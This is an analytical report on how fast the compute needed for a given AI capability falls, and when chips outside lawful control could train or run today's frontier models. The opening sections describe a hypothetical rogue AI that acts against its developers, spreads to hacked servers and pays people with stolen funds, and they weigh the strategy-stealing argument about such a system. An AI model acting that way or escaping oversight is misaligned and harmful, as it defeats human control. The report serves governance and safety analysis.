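# Algorithmic progress and how soon compute outside lawful control could match today's frontier AI

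## Why the share of compute held by lawful actors matters

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is any improvement in algorithms, training data or training methods that reduces the computing power, or "compute", a developer needs to reach a given capability. Developers use compute to train a model, which happens once, and to run it each time somebody gives it work. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. It includes models that companies keep for internal use, although most published measurements cover only released models. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford. As algorithmic progress reduces the compute required, people with far fewer chips become able to produce capabilities that previously only those organisations could.

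The speed of this fall matters for the problem of rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' and operators' intent and that no lawful party can stop at will. Some researchers take comfort that companies and governments own far more chips than a rogue system could plausibly get. They expect this advantage to let the lawful side win, even if its AI systems have to follow rules that the rogue one ignores.

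### The handicap and the reply to it

Rules limit what a defensive AI can do. It has to stay within the law because the people or organisations it acts for are liable for what it does. It may need a human's approval before it acts, and its developers may have trained it to be cautious even where that reduces its performance. The 2025 forum essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a defensive AI that finds a hostile system running on somebody else's server. It can shut the system down if the server's owner agrees. Otherwise, perhaps only an official police AI could act, and only if the hostile system were breaking the law. The hostile system, meanwhile, can spread to any server it manages to hack and hire people with money from stolen accounts. Legislators could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but looser rules would bring their own dangers and, according to the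 essay, would probably be hard to pass.

By obeying the law, the defender may gain money, staff, open channels of communication, public credibility, help from the authorities, and compute. A lawful company can buy chips openly and run them in large data centres, and with more chips it can run more copies of its models and train better ones. According to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% includes the chips of every other lawful owner, so it is not an estimate of what a rogue AI might control.

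A large enough share of compute could make up for the constraints on lawful actors. Suppose the lawful side holds 99 units of compute and a rogue AI holds 1, and that law, oversight and caution make each lawful unit only a tenth as effective. The lawful side still does work worth 9.9 units against the rogue AI's 1, or about 91% of the total. The two sides would be equal only if the handicap reached a factor of 99. This assumes that results grow in proportion to compute, which is doubtful for attacks that need to succeed only once.

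### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the clearest version of this argument in 2019. He imagined a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. The humans can split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence. With 100 equal players following the same strategy, each should expect 1% of the eventual influence, so the humans together should end up with about 99%. In practice they might do better, for example by cooperating to shut the AI down.

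The argument rests on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of comparable size could follow a matching plan and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence that, like money, is useful for many different goals. The assumption specifies flexible influence because people have not settled what they want from the distant future and need to keep their options open, whereas an AI with a fixed goal could commit to it at once. The name comes from game theory, where in some symmetric games the second player cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could have used it first.

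Christiano drew on a theorem from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. The theorem applies to games in which the players' shares are never negative and always add up to one. The game must also be symmetric, so that no player has a built-in advantage. For any whole number k, a coalition that contains at least k/(k+1) of the players and knows the strategy of the rest can secure an expected share of at least k/(k+1). The proof makes the splitting argument exact. The coalition divides itself into k groups, each the size of the opposition, and each group independently plays the opposition's strategy. By symmetry, all k+1 groups expect the same share, so the opposition can expect at most 1/(k+1). Setting k to 99 gives Christiano's figure.

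The theorem's guarantee is coarse. A coalition with 60% of the players faces an opposition of 40%, so it can form only one group of matching size and is guaranteed only half of the total. A minority coalition is guaranteed nothing. Taylor also constructed symmetric games in which a majority can take almost everything. In these games, the players who pick the most popular action split the prize, and the majority secretly agrees on an action chosen at random from a very long list. A minority therefore has no general way to protect even a modest share. This is encouraging for lawful actors while they hold the majority, but they would be in serious danger if they lost it.

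Taylor acknowledged that the game differs from the real world. The majority has to know what the minority is doing, and it seems easier for a small group to spy on a large one than the reverse. Copying is also hard, because a good move depends on the player's situation. If a rogue AI profits from a flaw in one bank's software, its opponents gain nothing by attacking the same bank. They would have to copy the AI's general method of turning circumstances into resources, and Taylor left open how anyone could infer that method by watching another agent.

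Christiano's own conditions begin with humans controlling most of the resources at the start. They must also have solved the alignment problem well enough to build AI systems that are both loyal and as capable as the unaligned one. Otherwise the unaligned AI has an advantage in thinking that humans cannot gain by copying. Finally, people must actually compete. Some may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems wise at the time, and others may care more about the present than about long-run influence. Christiano regarded this preference for the present as a one-time loss for the human side. With a 99 to 1 advantage, the loss would be small. If humans used half their resources for present needs, they would still have 49.5 units against 1, or 98% of the total.

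He listed eleven ways the assumption might fail and offered it as something to assume for the sake of argument, or to work towards, without asserting that it holds. Some readers have gone through much the same list and concluded that the assumption is false in practice, since humans quarrel among themselves, obey laws and taboos, and are easier to hurt than software is. The assumption is still useful as a baseline. It implies that the share of resources should decide the outcome if nothing else favours either side, and compute is the resource an AI system can least do without.

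### Counting compute

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so multiplying 1.5 by 2.2 and then adding 0.7 takes two. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs up to about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Because newer chips are faster, analysts often count chips in H100 equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

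Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for current language models is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and the number of passes through the data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on one pass through a trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At full speed, one H100 chip would need nearly two years to do this, and a thousand would need about 17 hours. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach full speed.

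Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, each token requires one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, plus some further work that grows with the length of the text. The same 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 2 × 10^13 for an answer of a thousand tokens. It would have to write three billion such answers before running it had used as much compute as training it. A service with many millions of users could plausibly reach that number. When OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* noted that a naive calculation put the compute for a year of running them on the same order as that for a year of training.

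Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An outsider with few chips could download or steal a finished model instead of training one. Compute outside lawful control may therefore be enough to run a capable model long before it is enough to train one, so the two dates need separate estimates.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. If a capability took 10^24 FLOP two years ago and takes 10^22 today, the requirement has fallen a hundredfold, or tenfold a year. The reduction can come from better model design or from cleaner data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data probably accounts for most of it, which would make "algorithmic" something of a misnomer. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the least training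 compute needed to reach a capability that somebody has already reached. Effective compute accounts for the same gains by multiplying actual compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date. A developer who spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as those of the reference year has 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

Sanctioned compute consists of chips whose use a lawful owner, a cloud provider or a government can see and stop. Outside compute consists of chips whose use none of these parties can both see and stop. If the world had a million H100 equivalents and smugglers had moved 10,000 of them into an unregistered building, outside compute would be 1% of the total and sanctioned compute 99%. Legal ownership alone does not determine which category a chip belongs to. A chip that intruders have taken over without its owner noticing counts as outside compute, while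 chips in a secret military data centre count as sanctioned because their own government can turn them off.

### A falling requirement and a fixed pool

Suppose a given capability requires R units of compute today, and that requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the capability requires R/g^t. If a pool of chips stays the same size, the requirement will eventually fall below the compute that the pool can provide.

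In the imaginary world above, suppose that training today's best model keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months, and the smugglers have 10,000 chips. If g is 10, they can train an equally capable model in three months once a year of algorithmic progress has passed. If g is 3, they have to wait a little over two years. Published estimates of g vary even more widely. Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60, with the upper figure coming from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, while Epoch AI's best guess is about 10.

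The smugglers could also start at once, but with a tenth of the chips, the run would take ten times as long, or 30 months. With g at 10, they would finish sooner, after 15 months, if they waited a year for the methods to improve. This assumes that the improvements reach them, through published research or leaks, and that methods which work on 100,000 chips also work on 10,000.

Their share of the world's compute is still 1% when they train the model, the same as at the start. Christiano's argument is about shares of compute, while the formula is about an absolute amount. Barnett makes a corresponding point about enforcement, that governments may track most chips and still fail if the rest are enough for a dangerous training run. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough, and controlling compute would probably no longer work as a way to govern AI.

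Lawful actors also benefit from better methods. If everyone's efficiency rises tenfold over the year, the smugglers' 10,000 chips do the work that 100,000 did before, and the 990,000 lawfully held chips do the work of 9.9 million. The ratio is still 99 to 1. A leading developer who again uses 100,000 chips for a three-month run now has ten times the effective compute that went into the old frontier model, so the smugglers can match the old model but remain behind the new one. This example assumes equal gains, though some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others.

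The date when compute outside lawful control can train or run a model as capable as today's best depends on R, on g and on the size of the pool. Whether that date matters, given that lawful actors will by then have better models, depends on what the capability is used for, and no value of g can settle it. A defender whose stronger model finds and repairs software flaws first may have little to fear from an attacker using last year's best model. But a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon last year can still do so after a better model appears. Epoch AI uses this case to explain why fast progress makes people nervous, since novices could have enough compute to train equivalent models themselves soon after frontier models become good enough to give such help. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* takes this worry furthest. It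 predicts that enforcement will become more invasive and less effective each year as training gets cheaper, and concludes that governments would have to restrict the technology before it spreads. People who agree on the date may still disagree about how dangerous it is, depending on whether they think the lawful side's stronger models can block such weapons.

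## Measuring how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

Estimating the date starts with choosing a value for g, the yearly fall in required compute. Published values differ in large part because there is little data, but also because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean two different rates.

### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress concerns capabilities that somebody has already reached, so researchers can measure it with just release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Progress at the frontier is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, for a given growth in compute. To measure it, researchers must estimate hypothetical results, such as how good a model trained with 2012 methods and today's compute would have been. They usually train several small models with the old methods and extrapolate to larger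 ones.

Catch-up progress governs how a capability spreads, because an outsider who wants last year's best model only has to repeat what somebody else has done. It can be faster than progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its outputs (distillation). They also know that the goal is reachable and may have heard how the first developer reached it. But frontier progress could instead be faster if extra compute brings steeply diminishing returns there, because a better method may then replace a very large amount of compute.

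In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, however, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a modest fixed score (15%, after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold. Someone who looked only at the frontier might therefore miss the importance of better methods and badly underestimate how fast capabilities spread.

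### From a halving time to a yearly factor

Some researchers report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute requirement falls by half. If that time is T, a year contains 12/T halvings, so the requirement falls by a factor of g = 2^(12/T) per year. A halving time of 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, which gives a factor of about 2.8. A halving time of 3 months gives a factor of 16, and 2 months gives 64.

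Small errors in the halving time matter more when progress is fast. Shortening it from 9 months to 8 raises the yearly factor from 2.5 to 2.8, while shortening it from 3 months to 2 raises the factor from 16 to 64. Other researchers report the fall in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. One order of magnitude a year is a factor of 10, and 1.76 orders is a factor of about 57.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

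In the more direct of the two methods, the researcher picks a score on some test and lists every model that reached it, with its release date and training compute. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date. The slope of the best straight line through these points gives the yearly fall in compute for that score. The researcher then repeats this for other scores and combines the slopes.

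MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, applied this method in December 2025 to models from 2023 to 2025. It took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights that the post's author chose by judgement, was 57, rounded to "60×" in the post's title. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This was lower than the weighted average because it also took earlier studies into account. Before the analysis, the author had believed the factor was 3.

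Epoch AI had already tried the method as a side check. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) sorted models into ten overlapping capability bands and fitted a line in each. The slopes implied that the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The researchers considered the method unreliable because each band had so few models, and put the result in an appendix.

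### Fitting capability to compute and time

The alternative is to fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and the date. The fit shows how much capability rises with compute and how much it rises each year when compute stays fixed. Dividing the yearly gain by the effect of compute converts it into compute saved.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, provided what became the standard figure. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They started from a known scaling law, in which the average prediction error L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

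L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. To account for algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the date, as if a newer model had more parameters and more data than it does. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

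Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which rounds to the "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The interval looks too narrow. When they pooled the ten best-fitting of about 90 versions, the halving time changed little, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year. Epoch AI reports a later calculation on updated data that gave an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

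The study is best read as history, because it ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, which the study leaves out. In this later stage, developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to update the estimate using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one score because the best models all score near the top of a single benchmark within a year or two. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when C equals D, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as C moves above D. Ho and colleagues estimated all the C and D values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

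They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k is the gain from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

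The comparison within families avoids a serious difficulty, which is that a statistical fit cannot easily separate the effects of more compute and better methods. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models tend to have both. When Ho and colleagues ignored this difficulty and fitted compute and date together, they got 20 times a year. When they estimated k from all models at once, which tends to credit compute with gains from better methods, they got 2.7 for the frontier.

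Another of their variants, which comes closer to measuring catch-up, followed the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not these were the most capable. It gave a rate of about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. So one team using one set of benchmark scores got results from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year, depending on choices that were all defensible.

| Estimate | Models | Fall per year | Range |
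|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | from 2023 | 6× | 1–50× |
| Same study, compute and date together | from 2023 | 20× | 7–40× |
| Same study, lines through cheapest models | from 2023 | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI, median and weighted mean | 2023–2025 | 16× and 57× | 2–30,000× |
| MIRI, forecast | following year | 20× | 2–200× |
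| Epoch AI, best guess | all training compute | 10× | 2–50× |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, the ranges for the lines show the spread between individual slopes, and the ranges for the forecast and the best guess are personal judgements. Anson Ho made Epoch AI's best guess, from February 2026, and is also first author on both statistical studies, so the agreement between these figures is weaker support than it looks.

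### How the estimates go wrong

The most visible problem is having too few models. At 45 points on the index, the slope in MIRI's analysis is nearly 30,000 times a year, based on only six models released between February and September 2025. The first is Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used more compute than the capability required, not because someone discovered a huge saving that week. Even without Grok 3, the slope at this threshold remains above 3,000 times a year.

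Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Implausible values like these are easy to spot, but they also raise the average. Dropping the 45-point threshold from MIRI's weighted mean, while keeping the other weights, would lower the mean from 57 to about 25.

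The statistical method has the same weakness, though less obviously. Its slope k depends on twelve LLaMA models. The training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 4 a year if k is estimated from the LLaMA 2 family alone, but by a factor of 20 with LLaMA 3.1, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Compute figures are another source of error. Developers of closed models rarely publish them, so analysts either estimate them or leave the models out. Estimates that are too low especially distort a line drawn through the models that used the least compute, because each one becomes a new minimum. An early version of MIRI's analysis put the fall at about 200 times a year, largely because of a couple of wrong entries. Leaving out an early model that used little compute makes the line start too high and fall too steeply. This may have happened with OpenAI's o1,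 which probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but has no good compute estimate. Leaving out efficient later models makes the fall look too slow.

Most figures also omit post-training compute. MIRI's author estimated it at less than a tenth of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models, though Grok 4 used much more. As developers use more compute for post-training, estimates that omit it will increasingly overstate the fall in training compute.

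Developers can also tune models to well-known benchmarks, so that scores rise faster than useful ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had published a score with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the published ones, a difference small enough to be chance. For comparison, the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year. At their value of k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. A bias of that size would change the yearly rate if it grew from year to year, but not if it stayed constant. The Intelligence Index was also biased towards newer models, because it included tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for those in 2023.

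Reasoning models complicate the measurement because they write out long chains of steps before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with an eleventh of the training compute, a rate of about 46 times a year. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, which cost roughly $38 to run instead of $3.40. The reduction in training compute was still largely real, since the two models performed about equally well before any reasoning training. The cost of use is also falling, by 5 to 10 times a year for a given score, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

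Perhaps the most damaging criticism concerns differences between laboratories. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit will attribute to compute some gains that came from methods, and progress over time will look too slow. If efficient laboratories enter the data late, their arrival will look like progress by everyone. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study found, an objection that Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called potentially devastating. Growth that slow would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

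Mertens and colleagues estimated each developer's efficiency separately and found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within a single company, the models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. The improvement shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the study period, or a factor of about 3.5 a year.

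The least compute needed for the 15% score fell much faster. Some developer had reached that score by January 2023 and the data ends in March 2025, so the 50-fold fall among major developers was at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, the fall was about 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year. Both 3.5-fold and 60-fold a year are thus reasonable readings of the same data. The lower figure describes what a typical developer gained, and the higher one compares the first model that reached the score with the later model, from any developer, that needed the least compute to do so. Which figure better fits an outsider depends on whose methods the outsider can copy.

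Nearly all these estimates assume that better methods save the same factor of compute in small and large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the standard model misspecified because better methods have so far saved a larger factor in large runs. A rate measured on big models may therefore be too high for somebody with a small cluster.

### The dispute over MIRI's figure

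A commenter on the post argued that the result was largely due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. In the commenter's view, their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so catching up with them was easy. Catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be slower, and a single average would describe neither case. The commenter also thought the method was unreliable because its slopes ranged from barely above 1 to many thousands.

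The author reran the analysis without the Grok and Llama models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. Several thresholds that did not involve those models also gave slopes between 16 and 26. The critic accepted that the original claim had been wrong, but pointed out that removing so few models still changed the average considerably, and preferred the median. The author replied that the spread in the slopes was a reason to distrust any particular number, but that most of them were above the old figure of 3.

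They disagreed less by the end. The critic still expected the method to overstate catch-up progress, because of benchmark tuning and the hidden compute used for reasoning, but agreed that 3 was too low. The exchange therefore weakened the case for the 60 in the title more than the case that progress had been faster than 3.

### The forecast for September 2026

The post also included a testable prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The author predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model that reached 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval extending a factor of ten in each direction. The critic expected about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of nearly 13 times, and gave an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. A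 model that used 3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The forecasts were so close that most outcomes would have been consistent with both. The critic's interval covered falls of about 4 to 60 times, and the author's interval was wider.

The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published the result, and the index no longer allows a direct check. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, the top score dropped from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. Two websites that republish the company's data show the effect on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* lists it at 32.9 and LLMBase at 25.4, although both give the same results on individual tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in June, and the version described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines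 nine tests, most of them new. According to Globaïa, which used to chart the index, the company re-scored only the newest models for version 5. A score of 65 is much harder to reach now than when the two made their forecasts.

A fairer test would find the least training compute used by any model that scores at least as high as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a scale that covers both old and new models. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model an ECI of 144, and Epoch AI publishes compute estimates for many of the models it tracks. If a model released by 29 September 2026 reached 144 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that would support the critic's forecast. The test would need some tolerance, because the ECI uses other benchmarks and Epoch AI's updates can move old scores by a few points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has fallen from 10th place at its release to 100th, but its rank does not show how much compute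 the models that overtook it needed.

### Choosing a rate

Nothing published in 2026 has narrowed the range much. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still found estimates differing by an order of magnitude. The paper studied whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate on its own. The rate at which training compute for a fixed capability falls accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in its answer, more than all its other inputs together.

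A factor of 3 a year is a sensible low estimate. It fits the long record up to 2023 and the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a standard knowledge test. Epoch AI derives a factor of 2 to 5 a year from that comparison, which also supports a rate near 3. But 3 probably understates catch-up today, since it leaves out most of post-training.

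The best central value is a fall of about 10 times. It is Ho's best guess and the median of Epoch AI's fitted lines, and it is close to the fall of nearly 13 times that MIRI's critic expected. The top of Ho's interval, 50 times, is a reasonable fast case because it covers most of MIRI's results without relying on the most erratic slopes.

The choice of rate matters more the further ahead one looks. If the compute requirement falls by 3, 10 or 50 times a year, it falls by 9, 100 or 2,500 times in two years, and by 243, 100,000 or more than 300 million times in five. Ho and colleagues warned about such extrapolation in 2024. Their rate implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but the largest gain they directly observed in their data was less than half that.

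## Finding which savings reach someone with little compute

The central estimate of a tenfold yearly fall describes well-equipped developers, who train large models, employ people who know unpublished methods and can learn from the outputs of the strongest systems. A party with few chips may be able to do none of this. Correcting the rate for such a party means checking whether each source of savings works in a small training run, whether outsiders can find out about it, and whether it needs a stronger model to exist first.

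### Savings that grow with the training run

Researchers measure a saving as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same performance, the gain is 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual assumption that this gain is the same in small and large training runs.

Their main experiment compared two language model designs. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which today's language models use, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. The researchers trained small versions of both, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They subtracted the part of the prediction error that no model can remove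 and plotted the rest against training compute C. The transformer's remaining error fell in proportion to C^-0.093 and the LSTM's in proportion to C^-0.067. On these curves, the LSTM needs several times more compute than the transformer to reach the same error, and that multiple grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

Epoch AI reported that the first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a gain of 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP gave a total gain of more than 20,000 times, or about 2.23 times a year. The revised version gives similar figures for the small runs (7.9 and 29 times) but a smaller total of 3,360 times for a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.1 times a year since 2012.

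Most of that total comes from two changes. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. The other change corrected how developers divide compute between model size and data. In an influential 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that parameters and data should grow equally. The two recipes perform about equally well near 10^20 FLOP, but the gap widens with more compute, and by 2023 the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else added a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of all progress on the same scale.

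To test the smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and put back the 2017 versions of four components. As compute increased, the older model's error fell almost as steeply as the modern one's (an exponent of 0.089), so these improvements save roughly the same modest factor in runs of any size. Their gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM predicts a 21.7-fold saving in a small model, but the measured saving from combining them was 7.9-fold.

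A single discovery can therefore look like steady progress. If developers only build larger transformers of the latest type, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. An outsider starting today already has the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe. Past progress of this kind reduces the compute they need at the start, but it does not mean the requirement will keep falling.

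The obvious weakness is that the paper draws conclusions about runs up to a million times larger than the LSTM runs in its first version, which used less than 10^17 FLOP, an amount one H100 at full speed could do in under two minutes. Epoch AI called this extrapolation heroic, since it stretches the overall evidence across five orders of magnitude, and scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The revised paper shows that the total gain depends heavily on the slopes, ranging from 485 to 35,860 times if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The direction of the result seems fairly safe to base policy on, but the 3,360-fold figure does not.

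Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used the first version's curves to calculate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain since 2017 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the switch to transformers.

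The gains from other methods may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. But Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reinforce its successes, probably works badly in very small models because they succeed too rarely. Data filtering may instead favour small runs, since one study found that it helps them and harms large ones.

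Some methods save more compute in larger runs, but this gives only limited protection against outsiders. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 for a run of 10^25 FLOP and by a factor of 3 for a run of 10^20. Anyone with 10^23 FLOP, which a few dozen H100s could supply within months, can now match the old 10^25 FLOP model. Someone limited to 10^20 FLOP gets only a somewhat better weak model. Correcting for scale therefore greatly reduces the estimated savings for a hobbyist with an afternoon of chip time, but only slightly for smugglers with 10,000 chips.

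### Tests on small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether limits on hardware would stop progress. They divided improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly in large runs. They added several of these improvements, one at a time, to two small copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained each model for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given error, divided by the number the modified model took, so a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

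| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal signals in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

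The first three changes don't require a large cluster, and the researchers concluded that hardware controls would slow progress without stopping it. FlashAttention also cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 without changing the FLOP count. Estimates based on FLOP miss this saving, even though it helps someone short of chips.

The evidence for the scale-dependent group is thinner. Multi-query and sparse attention did less harm in the larger model, but neither beat the unmodified model at either size. The large gains that Sanderson and colleagues assign to scale-dependent methods, such as 20 to 50 times for the transformer, come from their reading of earlier papers. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes also halved when the model roughly doubled in size. This is hard to interpret because the experiments covered only two model sizes and the training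 runs stopped long before the usual 600,000 steps.

Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, estimates in his summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He infers that laboratories with the most compute also have an advantage in finding new methods, because the best methods can look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI progress could accelerate itself, objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of H100s. This dispute matters for a rogue AI that has to do its own research, whereas an outsider who copies a published method doesn't need to search for one.

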